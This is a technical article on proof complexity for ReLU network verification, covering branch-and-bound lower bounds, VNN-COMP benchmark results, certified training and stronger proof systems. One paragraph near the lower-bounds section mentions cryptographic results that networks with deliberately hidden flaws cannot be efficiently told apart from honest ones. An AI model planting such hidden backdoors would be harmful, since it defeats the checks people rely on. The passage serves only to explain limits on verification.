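Dey and colleagues prove a bound for trees with general disjunctions under noise, but for the cross-polytope and not for a network. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/20 to each coefficient and raise the right-hand side of each inequality from 1/2 to 0.08n. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/2), the resulting region contains no integer point and every such tree has 2^(Ω(n)) nodes. The proof has three parts:

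- At a corner of the cube, the left side of the inequality that should exclude it consists only of noise. This noise is almost certainly below 0.08n at all 2ⁿ corners, so the region contains none of them.
- Consider points whose coordinates are all 0, 1/2 or 1, with at least 0.4n of them equal to 1/2. Without noise, the left side of every inequality would be at least 0.2n. The noise almost certainly lowers it by no more than 0.12n, so these points remain in the region.
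- If a leaf's branchings allow too many corners, some 0.4n coordinates take every combination of 0 and 1 among them. A suitable average of these corners has the value 1/2 in all those coordinates and lies in the region, so the leaf cannot close.

Using the constants in the proof, we calculate a lower bound of about 2^(0.029n) leaves, which is over 500 million for n = 1,000. As in the case without noise, the problem has 2ⁿ inequalities, so the result rules out an upper bound that is polynomial in the number of variables, but not one that is polynomial in the length of the problem.

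### Random programs with small trees

Fully random integer programs can be much easier than perturbed hard ones. In *Branch-and-Bound Solves Random Binary IPs in Polytime*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2020) maximise a linear function of n variables, each 0 or 1, under k constraints. They draw all coefficients independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and set each right-hand side to a fixed fraction of n, less than one half. For a fixed k, branch-and-bound needs only polynomially many nodes with good probability. The solver must always expand the node with the highest relaxed value, but it may branch on any fractional variable.

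Their proof uses a result by Dyer and Frieze that the integrality gap of such a program, the amount by which its relaxed optimum exceeds the true one, is typically only about (log n)²/n. The solver never branches on a node whose relaxed value is below the true optimum, so the relaxed values of all nodes it branches on lie within this gap. Dey and colleagues assign each of these nodes to a nearly optimal 0/1 point, with at most n nodes per point, and show that only polynomially many such points exist.

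Borst, Dadush and colleagues (2020), in *On the Integrality Gap of Binary Integer Programs with Gaussian Data*, extend the result to Gaussian coefficients. For a broad class of random programs with integrality gap G, they bound the tree size by roughly

$$n^{O(k)}\, e^{2\sqrt{2nG}}.$$

The bound is polynomial for fixed k if G is about (log n)²/n, but exponential if G grows in proportion to n. Clause networks do not belong to this class of programs, but the corresponding gap between their relaxed and true maxima is u/3, which grows in proportion to n. The Gaussian theorem also needs n to be at least 200k^4.5, which is over 6 million variables for 10 constraints.

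Borst, Dadush and Mikulincer (2022), in *Integrality Gaps for Random Integer Programs via Discrepancy*, allow coefficients that are small random integers, such as −1, 0 and 1. They also explain why such results cannot hold for every perturbed program. Any hard program can supply the average values of the random coefficients, and if the coefficients vary little enough around those averages, the optimal solution does not change. One example they give is MAX 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

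A small integrality gap does not guarantee a small tree either. For random travelling-salesman problems where the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel, the gap of a standard relaxation is also about (log n)²/n. Borst, Dadush and Mikulincer report that Frieze proved that the expected tree size for these problems is at least 2^(n^α) for some α between 0 and 1/20.

None of these polynomial bounds applies to a ReLU network. The mixed-integer encoding has four inequalities for every phase variable, so the number of constraints grows with the number of variables. A network with 300 unstable neurons has 1,200 such inequalities, and the Gaussian theorem would require over 10¹⁶ variables for that many constraints.

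For networks with random weights, the closest result is an upper bound by Hanin and Rolnick on the expected number of linear regions, cited in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The bound is exponential in the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. Like the worst-case count of regions given earlier, it is useful when a network has few inputs. There appears to be no theorem that guarantees polynomial-size trees for random networks with hundreds of inputs.

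## Do the hard networks resemble trained ones?

Training produces neither clause networks nor random weights, so the theorems above do not directly bound the length of proofs about trained networks. But we can compare the networks in those theorems with trained ones, feature by feature. Most of the figures for trained networks come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

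| Feature | Clause network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 1 | From 1 (SafeNLP, sentences) to about 20 (CIFAR-100, photographs) |
| Inputs per neuron | At most 3 | 30 in SafeNLP, 50 in most layers of ACAS Xu |
| Weights into the hidden layer | 1 or 1/3, with either sign | Whatever training produces |
| Input region | The whole cube, so each input covers its full range | For photographs, usually 0.8% to 6.3% of each pixel's range |
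| Unstable neurons at the root | All | 13% to 26% in an example from Zhou and colleagues |
| Margin and root relaxation error | The margin is smaller at every threshold for which the bound holds | The margin was larger in at least 27% of proved properties |

The figure for unstable neurons comes from a network with 6,244 neurons, 800 to 1,600 of which Zhou and colleagues classify as unstable. The competition's benchmark overview lists parameters and input dimensions but not unstable neurons. The last row comes from a competition entry, discussed below, that never branches.

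Depth does not distinguish the hard networks from trained ones. SafeNLP's networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, yet complete verifiers need to branch for many of their properties.

Hard and trained networks differ more in their number of activation regions. In a clause network, the literal units show on which side of 1/2 each input lies, so every corner of the cube has its own region. With 100 inputs, this gives over 10³⁰ regions. Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 bound for random weights grows roughly like the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs, and in their experiments the counts stayed at that order during training. For ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons and five inputs, that estimate is about 2 × 10¹² if we ignore constants, while the worst-case bound calculated earlier was 2 × 10³⁸. Proofs can be much shorter than either number, because a leaf can cover many regions. The input-splitting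 trees that Rubies-Royo and colleagues found for one ACAS Xu property had about 100 nodes per network.

### The same clause network on a small region

Of all the features in the table, the size of the input region matters most for clause networks. (The calculations in this subsection are made here and not taken from a publication.)

Restricting the inputs of a clause network, for any formula, to a box of radius less than 1/2 around a corner of the cube gives the clause-network version of a robustness property, which asks whether the output stays acceptable near one given input. On this box, every literal value stays on one side of 1/2, so all literal units are stable. The clause units may be unstable, but they enter the output with a minus sign. Maximizing the output over the relaxation therefore sets each clause unit to the smallest value its two lower inequalities allow, which is max(0,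 s). This makes the relaxation exact, so the root closes without a split for every property that holds on the box.

Around other inputs, it is enough to split the variables whose interval contains 1/2 in its interior, each at 1/2. If there are k of them, the tree has at most 2ᵏ leaves. For a random input and a radius of 1/255, a common choice for photographs, about 8 of 1,000 variables have such an interval, and splitting 8 variables gives at most 256 leaves. On the whole cube, the same network can require 2^(Ω(n)) leaves.

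We can move the hard problem into the small box by rescaling the inputs. With radius 1/255, this multiplies the weights on the inputs by 127.5, so moving a pixel by less than 1% of its range changes a variable from false to true. A network trained to ignore small changes should not react this strongly, although an ordinary network could in some directions.

### What current verifiers solve

In the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN settled the most instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples on the 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools seem to be converging on α,β-CROWN's design, which is branch-and-bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances,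 or 94%.

The 2026 entry SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes bounds for the whole input region without branching, so each property it proves has a branch-and-bound tree with a single node. Excluding SAT ReLU, where SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results, it proved 513 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,932.

The table shows selected benchmarks. "Settled" counts both proofs and counterexamples and gives the best share achieved by any tool.

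| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved without branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 139 | 54 |
| SafeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 418 | 161 |
| MalBeWare, malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 121 | 120 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 18 | 0 |
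| LSNC-ReLU, quadrotor control | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 68 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% | 139 | 0 |
| CORA, small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% | 25 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 127 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63% | 27 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU, random formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% | 50 | unreliable |

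The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. SuperSimple proved nearly all the MalBeWare properties that hold, on networks with up to 1.5 million parameters, but none for the quadrotor controller, which has only 275. The controller's properties cover large rings of states rather than small neighbourhoods of single inputs.

SAT ReLU is the benchmark closest to a clause network. Each of its networks encodes a random formula with three literals per clause, 2 to 100 variables and at most five clauses per variable. Four tools settled all 100 instances, so on these benchmarks the constructed networks were easier than many trained ones. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which describe how proof size grows and can be small for 100 variables. The encoding also differs from Soltanalian's because it uses a second output to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. α,β-CROWN can also pass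 small networks to a mixed-integer solver, which uses general cuts that the bounds for triangle relaxations do not cover. Formulas with several hundred variables would be a better test.

The competition results do not include tree sizes, but *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists some for α,β-CROWN. On five classifiers of digits or small photographs, the sizes (presumably averages) range from 163 to 2,535 nodes. A tree with 2,535 nodes has 1,268 leaves, or about 2¹⁰. These figures are rough, since a run that ends in a counterexample or a timeout leaves an unfinished tree, but they are far smaller than 2ⁿ for networks with hundreds of neurons.

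### What a timeout shows

The size of a completed tree is an upper bound on the size of the shortest proof. A search that times out gives no bound, because the property might still have a proof with ten leaves, or it might be false.

The ACAS Xu networks have not changed, but verifying them has become much faster. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times for the ten properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The early timeouts therefore did not mean that these instances required long proofs.

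Results also vary widely between tools in the same year. On the quadrotor controller, two tools proved all 68 true properties, while PyRAT, which placed third overall, proved none. On SAT ReLU, five tools proved all 50 unsatisfiable instances, while NNV, n2v and SobolBox proved none.

Standard branch-and-bound spends some of its time on work that the proof does not need. It computes a bound at every inner node of the tree, but none of these bounds closes its case, so the certificate omits them and keeps only the splits made at those nodes. BMiner, a method from Ren and colleagues, avoids part of this work by splitting several neurons at once and then searching backwards for the point where the case first closes. On 500 problems, it reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

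A reported proof is weaker evidence without a certificate. The competition checks counterexamples by running them, but it detects a wrong "holds" result only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list making proofs mandatory as a longer-term goal. Those proofs would also provide the size measurements that are missing now.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Training can change the answer much more than the choice of verifier does. ReLU-stability training, an early approach from around 2018, adds a penalty to the training objective for neurons whose bounds allow both phases, so the finished network has fewer neurons to split.

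Certified training instead includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes an interval for every neuron by interval arithmetic and trains the network on the worst output these intervals allow. Intervals grow from layer to layer in proportion to the absolute values of the weights, so training favors networks whose intervals stay narrow. A narrow interval is less likely to contain zero, so fewer neurons should be unstable.

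Networks trained only on such bounds are easy to verify but less accurate. Adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs an attack can find, has the opposite problem. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time.

Recent methods mix the two. For each wrong class, let z_adv be the lead of the correct class at the input the attack found, and z_IBP the lowest lead the intervals allow. One method, CC-IBP, applies the usual classification loss to

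$$(1-\alpha)\,z_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,z_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. If the correct class leads by 2 at the attacked input but the interval lower bound on that lead is −4, then α = 0.25 gives a combined margin of 0.5. De Palma adds an adversarially trained teacher and trains the new network to compute similar values in its last hidden layer. The new network has much higher certified robustness than its teacher. Both networks have the same architecture and learn the same task, so the difference in verifiability comes from the training objective.

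The networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP, another method that combines attacks with interval bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on six of these networks before the competition, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. We calculated the last column, which gives timeouts as a share of the properties that α,β-CROWN either proved or left undecided.

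| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 7.8% |
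| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 12.4% |

These networks are much less accurate than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which exceed 95%. They reach about 85% at the smaller radius and 57% at the larger one. De Palma also concludes that making networks verifiable still significantly reduces their standard accuracy.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At radius 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all the open properties were true, the wide network would be more robust, with 74.6% against 72.6%.

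### Structure or selection?

One explanation for the small trees is that trained networks have structure that keeps proofs short. There is a precedent in SAT solving, where solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software checking but can fail on random formulas with several hundred. The competing explanation is that verification looks easy because people choose tiny input regions and train networks to suit the verifier.

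Tools succeed partly because of which problems the benchmarks include. The MetaRoom benchmark, which tests image classifiers against camera movement, includes shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre, and tools settled 99% of it. Some VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues tested the same network at several radii because difficulty depends on the radius as well as on the network's size.

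But other benchmarks favor hard instances. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every image that a simple bound computation could verify, so SuperSimple proved nothing there. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark does so more strongly. Kaulen took 18 of its 60 instances from runs that had timed out and another 18 from runs that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 63% of this sample, whereas α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the original 60,000 properties.

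A small radius is also only part of the explanation. In the table above, the networks for radius 8/255 have fewer timeouts than those for 2/255. Their training was adapted to the larger radius, and their accuracy is much lower. ACAS Xu supports the structural explanation better, since its networks date from 2017, before certified training became common, and its properties are not limited to tiny neighbourhoods. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which, as we have seen, by itself limits how large a tree must be.

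Adversarially trained networks also learn from data, yet verifiers mostly fail on them. So if some structure keeps trees small, learning from data does not guarantee that a network will have it.

It also depends on how a network represents its function. Relusplitter, another competition benchmark, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe the results as harder to verify, although two tools still settled all 120 instances in the set, which also contains original networks. In theory, such rewriting can make trees exponentially large, as the following construction shows. (It is made here and not taken from a publication.)

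Take any trained network with n inputs and a property y ≤ τ that holds on a box with centre c and radius ε. Write tᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ and add

$$K\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t_i)-t_i\bigr)$$

to the output. This is the cancelling-pair network again, shifted and scaled, so the output stays the same on every input. Choose K so large that Kε/4 exceeds the difference between τ and the smallest output on the box.

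Now consider the 2ⁿ inputs for which every tᵢ is ε/2 or −ε/2. If two of them reach the same leaf of a neuron-splitting tree, the leaf has not fixed the phases of some pair i on which they differ. At their midpoint, the triangle relaxation allows this pair to add at least Kε/4, while the original network can contribute the average of its two real outputs. The total exceeds τ, so the leaf cannot close. Every neuron-splitting tree therefore has at least 2ⁿ leaves, or 2⁷⁸⁴ for a digit classifier with 784 pixels. (As before, this assumes that neuron bounds come only from the box and the splits.)

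The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so no test of accuracy or robustness can distinguish them. Relaxing each pair jointly removes the added difficulty. Training is unlikely to produce such exact pairs, but the example shows that a lower bound on tree size depends on the weights and not only on the function the network computes.

### Lower bounds for trained networks

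None of the lower bounds discussed so far concerns a network trained on data. An exponential bound describes how proof size grows over an infinite family of networks, so it cannot be stated for a single trained network. To prove one for trained networks, one would have to specify how the architecture and the data grow, and then prove something about the weights that training produces. This difficulty does not arise for random formulas, because their distribution is known exactly.

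For a single trained network, we can still look for a concrete number. The following method, also derived here, generalises the argument for the cancelling pairs.

1. Choose N inputs from the box and record the phase of every neuron for each.
2. For each pair of inputs, fix all neurons whose phases agree and compute the relaxed maximum with the root's neuron bounds.
3. If this maximum exceeds the threshold, no closed leaf can contain both inputs, because a leaf that contains both can only have fixed neurons on which they agree.
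4. If this is the case for all pairs, every neuron-splitting tree that uses these bounds has at least N leaves.

With 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 linear programs. The resulting bound can never exceed the number of inputs tried, so the method cannot prove an astronomically large bound. But it could show whether a tree with 1,268 leaves is close to the smallest possible, which running times cannot do.

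Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain networks with deliberately hidden flaws from honestly trained ones. This limits how quickly anyone can find proofs, because an efficient program that always found proofs for the honestly trained networks would expose the flawed ones, which have none. It does not limit the length of the proofs, since an honestly trained network might have a short proof that is easy to check once someone supplies it.

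## Can stronger proof systems or better search avoid the bounds?

Each exponential lower bound holds for particular proof formats, so a verifier might avoid it by writing proofs in a stronger format. Better search within the same format cannot avoid the bound, but it might find proofs close to the shortest the format allows.

### Adding definitions to resolution

Extended resolution, which Tseitin introduced in 1966, extends resolution with one rule. A proof may introduce a new variable e, together with clauses that make e equivalent to a formula over earlier variables (*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver*, 2021). To define e as p ∧ q, the proof adds the clauses (e ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q), (¬e ∨ p) and (¬e ∨ q). Such definitions cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because we can always give e the value its definition requires.

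This rule makes pigeonhole proofs short. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, describe a construction by Cook for pigeons 0 to n and holes 1 to n. Let x_ph mean that pigeon p is in hole h. The proof removes pigeon n and hole n, and if another pigeon was in hole n, that pigeon moves to the hole that pigeon n has left. The new variables describe the positions after this move:

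$$x'_{ph} \;\leftrightarrow\; x_{ph} \lor (x_{pn} \land x_{nh}).$$

The pigeonhole clauses for the remaining n pigeons and n − 1 holes now follow by resolution:

- **Every pigeon has a hole.** If pigeon p was in a hole h below n, x′_ph is true. If it was in hole n, pigeon n must have been in some other hole h, and x′_ph is true for that h.
- **No two pigeons share a hole.** Suppose x′_ph and x′_qh are both true. Then p and q were both in h, or one of them was in h with pigeon n, or both were in hole n. The original clauses forbid all three.

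Repeating this until one hole is left takes on the order of n⁴ clauses. Grosof and colleagues reduce this to about (5/2)n³ by encoding "at most one pigeon per hole" more compactly. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.5 billion clauses, while ordinary resolution needs at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Their proofs use DRAT, the standard certificate format for SAT solvers. Buss and Thapen (2021), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, explain that DRAT is as strong as extended resolution if proofs may introduce new variables. So SAT solvers already have a format for such proofs but rarely find them. According to Grosof and colleagues, leading solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs of the pigeonhole clauses and take exponential time. Buss and Thapen know of no broadly applicable heuristic for choosing useful new variables.

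Some proof systems add no variables but allow a clause that holds "without loss of generality". The clause need not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it leaves a satisfiable formula satisfiable. One of these systems has polynomial-size proofs for pigeonhole, Tseitin and clique-colouring formulas, although clique-colouring is hard for cutting planes and for trees with general disjunctions. A solver has found pigeonhole proofs of a related kind automatically. It was much faster than ordinary clause learning, but its running time still appeared to be exponential.

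### Frege systems

A Frege system is a textbook calculus for propositional logic in which each line is a formula derived from earlier lines by a fixed set of rules. In extended Frege, a line can be a Boolean circuit, which can reuse an intermediate result that a formula would have to repeat. Extended Frege and extended resolution can simulate each other with only a polynomial increase in size.

In Cook's construction, each new variable refers to three earlier ones, so a definition written out in full triples in length with every round. Krajíček notes that the construction therefore gives Frege proofs with polynomially many steps but large size. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives a different proof that counts the pigeons and is polynomial in total size.

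Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege or extended Frege on any family of formulas. Akbar Tabatabai and Jalali (2026), in *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics*, write that the Frege system "still resists all known lower-bound techniques". The known bounds restrict the lines in some way:

| System | What a line may contain | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frege of depth d | Formulas with at most d layers of "and" and "or" | exp(Ω(n^(1/(4d−2)))) for pigeonholes |
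| Frege of depth 2 with modular gates | Also counts modulo a prime | Superpolynomial for random formulas with clause width up to about log n |
| Tree-like Frege | Formulas below a size limit | Superpolynomial for specially constructed formulas |
| Frege | Any formula | None above polynomial |
| Extended Frege, extended resolution | Circuits, or clauses with defined variables | None above polynomial |

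Håstad proved the first bound, as cited in *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025). It weakens quickly with depth, from an exponent of n^(1/6) at depth 2 to n^(1/38) at depth 10. Conneryd proved the second in a paper that discloses that two OpenAI language models mainly conceived its proofs. De Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues proved the third in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026).

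If NP differs from coNP, each of these systems lacks short proofs for some true statements. But the random 3-CNFs used to build the hard clause networks might have short Frege proofs.

### What a definition means for a network

Take the pigeonhole clause network in which each of m satisfied clauses contributes 1, with the property y ≤ m − 1/2. Triangle-based trees and clause learning over phases both need exponential size here. With definitions, a polynomial-size proof is possible. (This derivation and the others about networks in this section do not come from a publication, except where the text names one.)

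Let pᵢ stand for xᵢ ≥ 1/2. If every literal of some clause is false under these truth values, all its literal units output 0 and the clause contributes at most 0. The other clauses contribute at most 1 each, so y ≤ m − 1 and no violation is possible. Each original clause, written in the variables pᵢ, therefore follows from one Farkas certificate. For 20 holes this takes 4,221 certificates, and Cook's construction then completes the proof.

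The same method turns any extended-resolution refutation of a formula into a proof about its clause network, adding one certificate per clause. Proving a superpolynomial lower bound on clause networks for verifiers that allow such definitions would therefore also prove the first superpolynomial lower bound for extended resolution.

A definition in a network can be an invariant, which is a relation between neurons that holds for every input, such as the inequality that Res\*(T) introduced for each cancelling pair. It can also be an auxiliary neuron. Since min(b, c) = b − ReLU(b − c) and max(a, d) = a + ReLU(d − a), two extra ReLUs can compute Cook's x′_ph from three inputs. These ReLUs don't need to connect to the output, so they don't change the network's function.

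### Proofs about a smaller network

An abstraction replaces the whole network with a simpler one. The method of Elboher and colleagues adds a separate proof that the simpler network covers every output of the original.

The abstraction merges neurons with similar output bounds and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In one example, three neurons have outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], with outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the abstract network adds this interval to the next neuron's bias. The checker recomputes the interval but need not decide which neurons to merge. If the abstract network is too coarse to satisfy the property, the method refines it and tries again. The verifier writes certificates only after a version passes.

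Merging neurons into intervals cannot reduce the number of leaves in the smallest tree. Suppose a neuron-splitting tree proves the property for the abstract network, and the original network uses the same neuron bounds. At every relaxed point of the original, the removed neurons lie within their intervals, so the point corresponds to a relaxed point of the abstract network. Any leaf that closes for the abstract network therefore also closes for the original. The abstraction can shrink each leaf's certificate and speed up the search, but all lower bounds on the number of leaves still apply.

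Merging ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) makes the bounds on the cancelling pairs worse. It discards the neurons' connection to x, so each pair can contribute up to 2 instead of 1/2. An abstraction that replaces ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x avoids the exponential tree, and proving it correct takes only two cases per pair. It uses a relation between the two neurons, which separate intervals cannot express.

### Semidefinite and sum-of-squares certificates

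All the certificates so far combine linear inequalities. We can also describe a ReLU exactly with a quadratic equation:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z(z-s) = 0.$$

The equation requires z to be 0 or s, and the inequalities select the larger one. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix M. It requires vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, but does not require the entries to equal those products. Anderson and colleagues report that such relaxations are tighter than linear ones but take more computation and still leave a relaxation error.

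For a cancelling pair, the basic version is no tighter than the triangles. Let a be the relaxed value of ReLU(x) and b that of ReLU(−x). The points (x, a, b) = (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) both satisfy the quadratic equations a(a − x) = 0 and b(b + x) = 0, but the network cannot produce the second, because b should be 1 when x = −1. The relaxation requires the linear inequalities to hold only on average, and the average of the two points, (0, 1/2, 0), satisfies them, so the pair can still contribute 1/2. As with triangles, a leaf cannot close until the tree has decided every pair, so the tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves.

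Multiplying inequalities together removes this error. Both ab and (a − x)(b + x) are non-negative for real ReLUs, and the quadratic equations imply

$$(a-b-x)^2 + ab + (a-x)(b+x) = 0.$$

A sum of three non-negative terms is zero only if each term is zero, so a − b − x = 0. One such identity per pair proves that the network's output is 0, without any splits. This is a small example of a sum-of-squares certificate, a polynomial identity in which squares and products of known inequalities prove a bound. A checker can verify the certificate just by expanding the polynomials.

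Raising the degree makes these certificates stronger but much larger. The matrix for degree D has a row for every product of at most D/2 variables, with repeats allowed. With 100 variables, that is 5,151 rows for degree 4 and 96,560,646 for degree 10.

For random 3-CNFs with a fixed number of clauses per variable, the results by Grigoriev and Schoenebeck mentioned earlier show that the sum-of-squares degree must grow in proportion to n. Their argument replaces each clause with a stronger condition, a parity equation that requires an odd number of the clause's literals to be true. Gaussian elimination can quickly show that a random system of these equations has no solution, but low-degree sum-of-squares proofs cannot show this. Since the clauses are weaker than the equations, low-degree proofs cannot refute them either. *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) cites a 2001 paper by Grigoriev with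 a linear degree bound for parity.

This bound also carries over to clause networks. On 0/1 inputs that satisfy a clause, its literal units output vⱼ/2 and its clause unit outputs (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 1)/3. If we substitute these expressions into a certificate for a threshold below m/3, every ReLU constraint becomes a consequence of one clause on three 0/1 variables. The certificate then becomes a refutation of the formula, with degree larger by at most a constant factor. So the certificate needs degree proportional to n, and its matrix is exponentially large. This argument covers certificates for the whole input box, not trees that use semidefinite bounds at their leaves.

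### A learned splitting rule

A perfect branching rule would build the smallest tree the format allows. On the cancelling pairs, even that tree has 2ⁿ leaves. But on the network that computes the maximum of d inputs, a good branching order gives d leaves, and a poor one can make the tree exponentially larger. Learning a branching rule can therefore help only where the smallest tree is much smaller than the one existing rules build.

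*Learning to Split*, by Swisa and Katz, trains a splitting rule for Marabou by reinforcement learning. The rule uses the neuron bounds, the scores from existing heuristics and the state of the search to choose a neuron and the phase to examine first. Training starts by imitating existing heuristics and continues with the rule's own decisions. Training used about 5% of the queries and took about two hours for each of two sets of ACAS Xu properties. All the rules in the comparison make the same first three splits, and each query has a one-hour limit.

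| Queries | Splitting rule | Proved | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Mean time (s) | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Learned | 105 | 42 | 23 | 693 | 838,987 |
| Safety | Polarity | 103 | 40 | 27 | 771 | 795,487 |
| Safety | BaBSR | 104 | 41 | 25 | 776 | 779,218 |
| Safety | Pseudo-Impact | 84 | 23 | 63 | 1,347 | 1,183,587 |
| Robustness | Learned | 2,595 | 253 | 122 | 328 | 235,691 |
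| Robustness | Polarity | 2,574 | 252 | 144 | 349 | 222,904 |
| Robustness | BaBSR | 2,550 | 244 | 176 | 377 | 265,503 |
| Robustness | Pseudo-Impact | 2,319 | 88 | 563 | 750 | 732,681 |

The learned rule solves the most queries and reduces the mean time by 10% on safety and 6% on robustness compared with Polarity, the fastest existing rule. According to the abstract, it also needs fewer iterations, but it needed over 5% more than Polarity in both sets. An iteration is a pass through the solver's main loop, not a tree node, and timeouts cut some runs short. The results therefore show that verification was faster, but not that the trees were smaller.

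The training signal may be part of the reason. The penalty for a split is the number of splits in the subtree below it, divided by the number in a full binary tree over all unfixed neurons. With 100 unfixed neurons, a subtree with a million splits gets a penalty below 10⁻²⁴. Good and bad splits therefore get almost the same penalty near the root, where a bad choice enlarges the tree most.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

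A proof system is automatable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the lengths of the statement and its shortest proof. Finding proofs this quickly is NP-hard for both resolution (Atserias and Müller, *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, 2019) and cutting planes (Göös, Koroth, Mertz and Pitassi, *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard*, 2020). Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time search method, learned or not, will therefore sometimes miss a short proof in these systems.

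The result for resolution extends to clause learning on ReLU networks. A short resolution refutation of a formula gives a short clause-learning proof about the formula's clause network, by the same certificates as for the pigeonhole network. The earlier translation turns any such proof back into a resolution refutation in polynomial time. So if a verifier could always find clause-learning proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, it could also find resolution refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest refutation.

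Small trees are easier to find. Suppose a network has n unstable neurons and a neuron-splitting tree with at most S leaves. One child of the root then has a tree with at most S/2 leaves. A search method that Beame and Pitassi developed for tree-like resolution uses this fact:

1. For each neuron and each phase, search recursively for a tree with at most half the allowed number of leaves.
2. As soon as one search succeeds, keep that split and continue with the other child, using the original limit S.

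The method never has to reverse a split, because adding a constraint cannot make the smallest tree larger. Whichever neuron was chosen, the other child therefore has a tree with at most S leaves. The search solves at most about (2n²)^(log₂ S) linear programs, so it runs in quasi-polynomial time if S is polynomial in n. But for n = 300 and S = 1,024, the bound is about 4 × 10⁵², so the method is far too slow in practice.

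### Changing the network or the property

Each of the lower bounds applies only to particular families of networks, so a user can train another network instead of verifying a hard one. Certified training exploits this, though it usually loses some accuracy.

For some properties, one additional neuron is enough. Suppose the output y must not exceed τ, and the user deploys

$$y' = y - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-\tau) = \min(y,\tau)$$

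instead. Since ReLU(y − τ) ≥ y − τ, the new output satisfies y′ ≤ τ, and this one-line proof works however large the rest of the network is. If the original property held on the whole input domain, the outputs stay the same. Nobody has to prove that they do, because the clipped network is the one in use.

Clipping works well for enforcing a limit on a controller's output. It does not work for the robustness of an image classifier, where the correct class depends on the image. The clip would have to force the correct class near each image, which requires knowing that class in advance.

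The user can also keep the network and weaken the property. Raising the threshold makes the trees for the cancelling pairs smaller, but clause networks from random formulas can require exponentially large trees until the threshold is high enough to close the root. Restricting the inputs to a small box works better for these clause networks.

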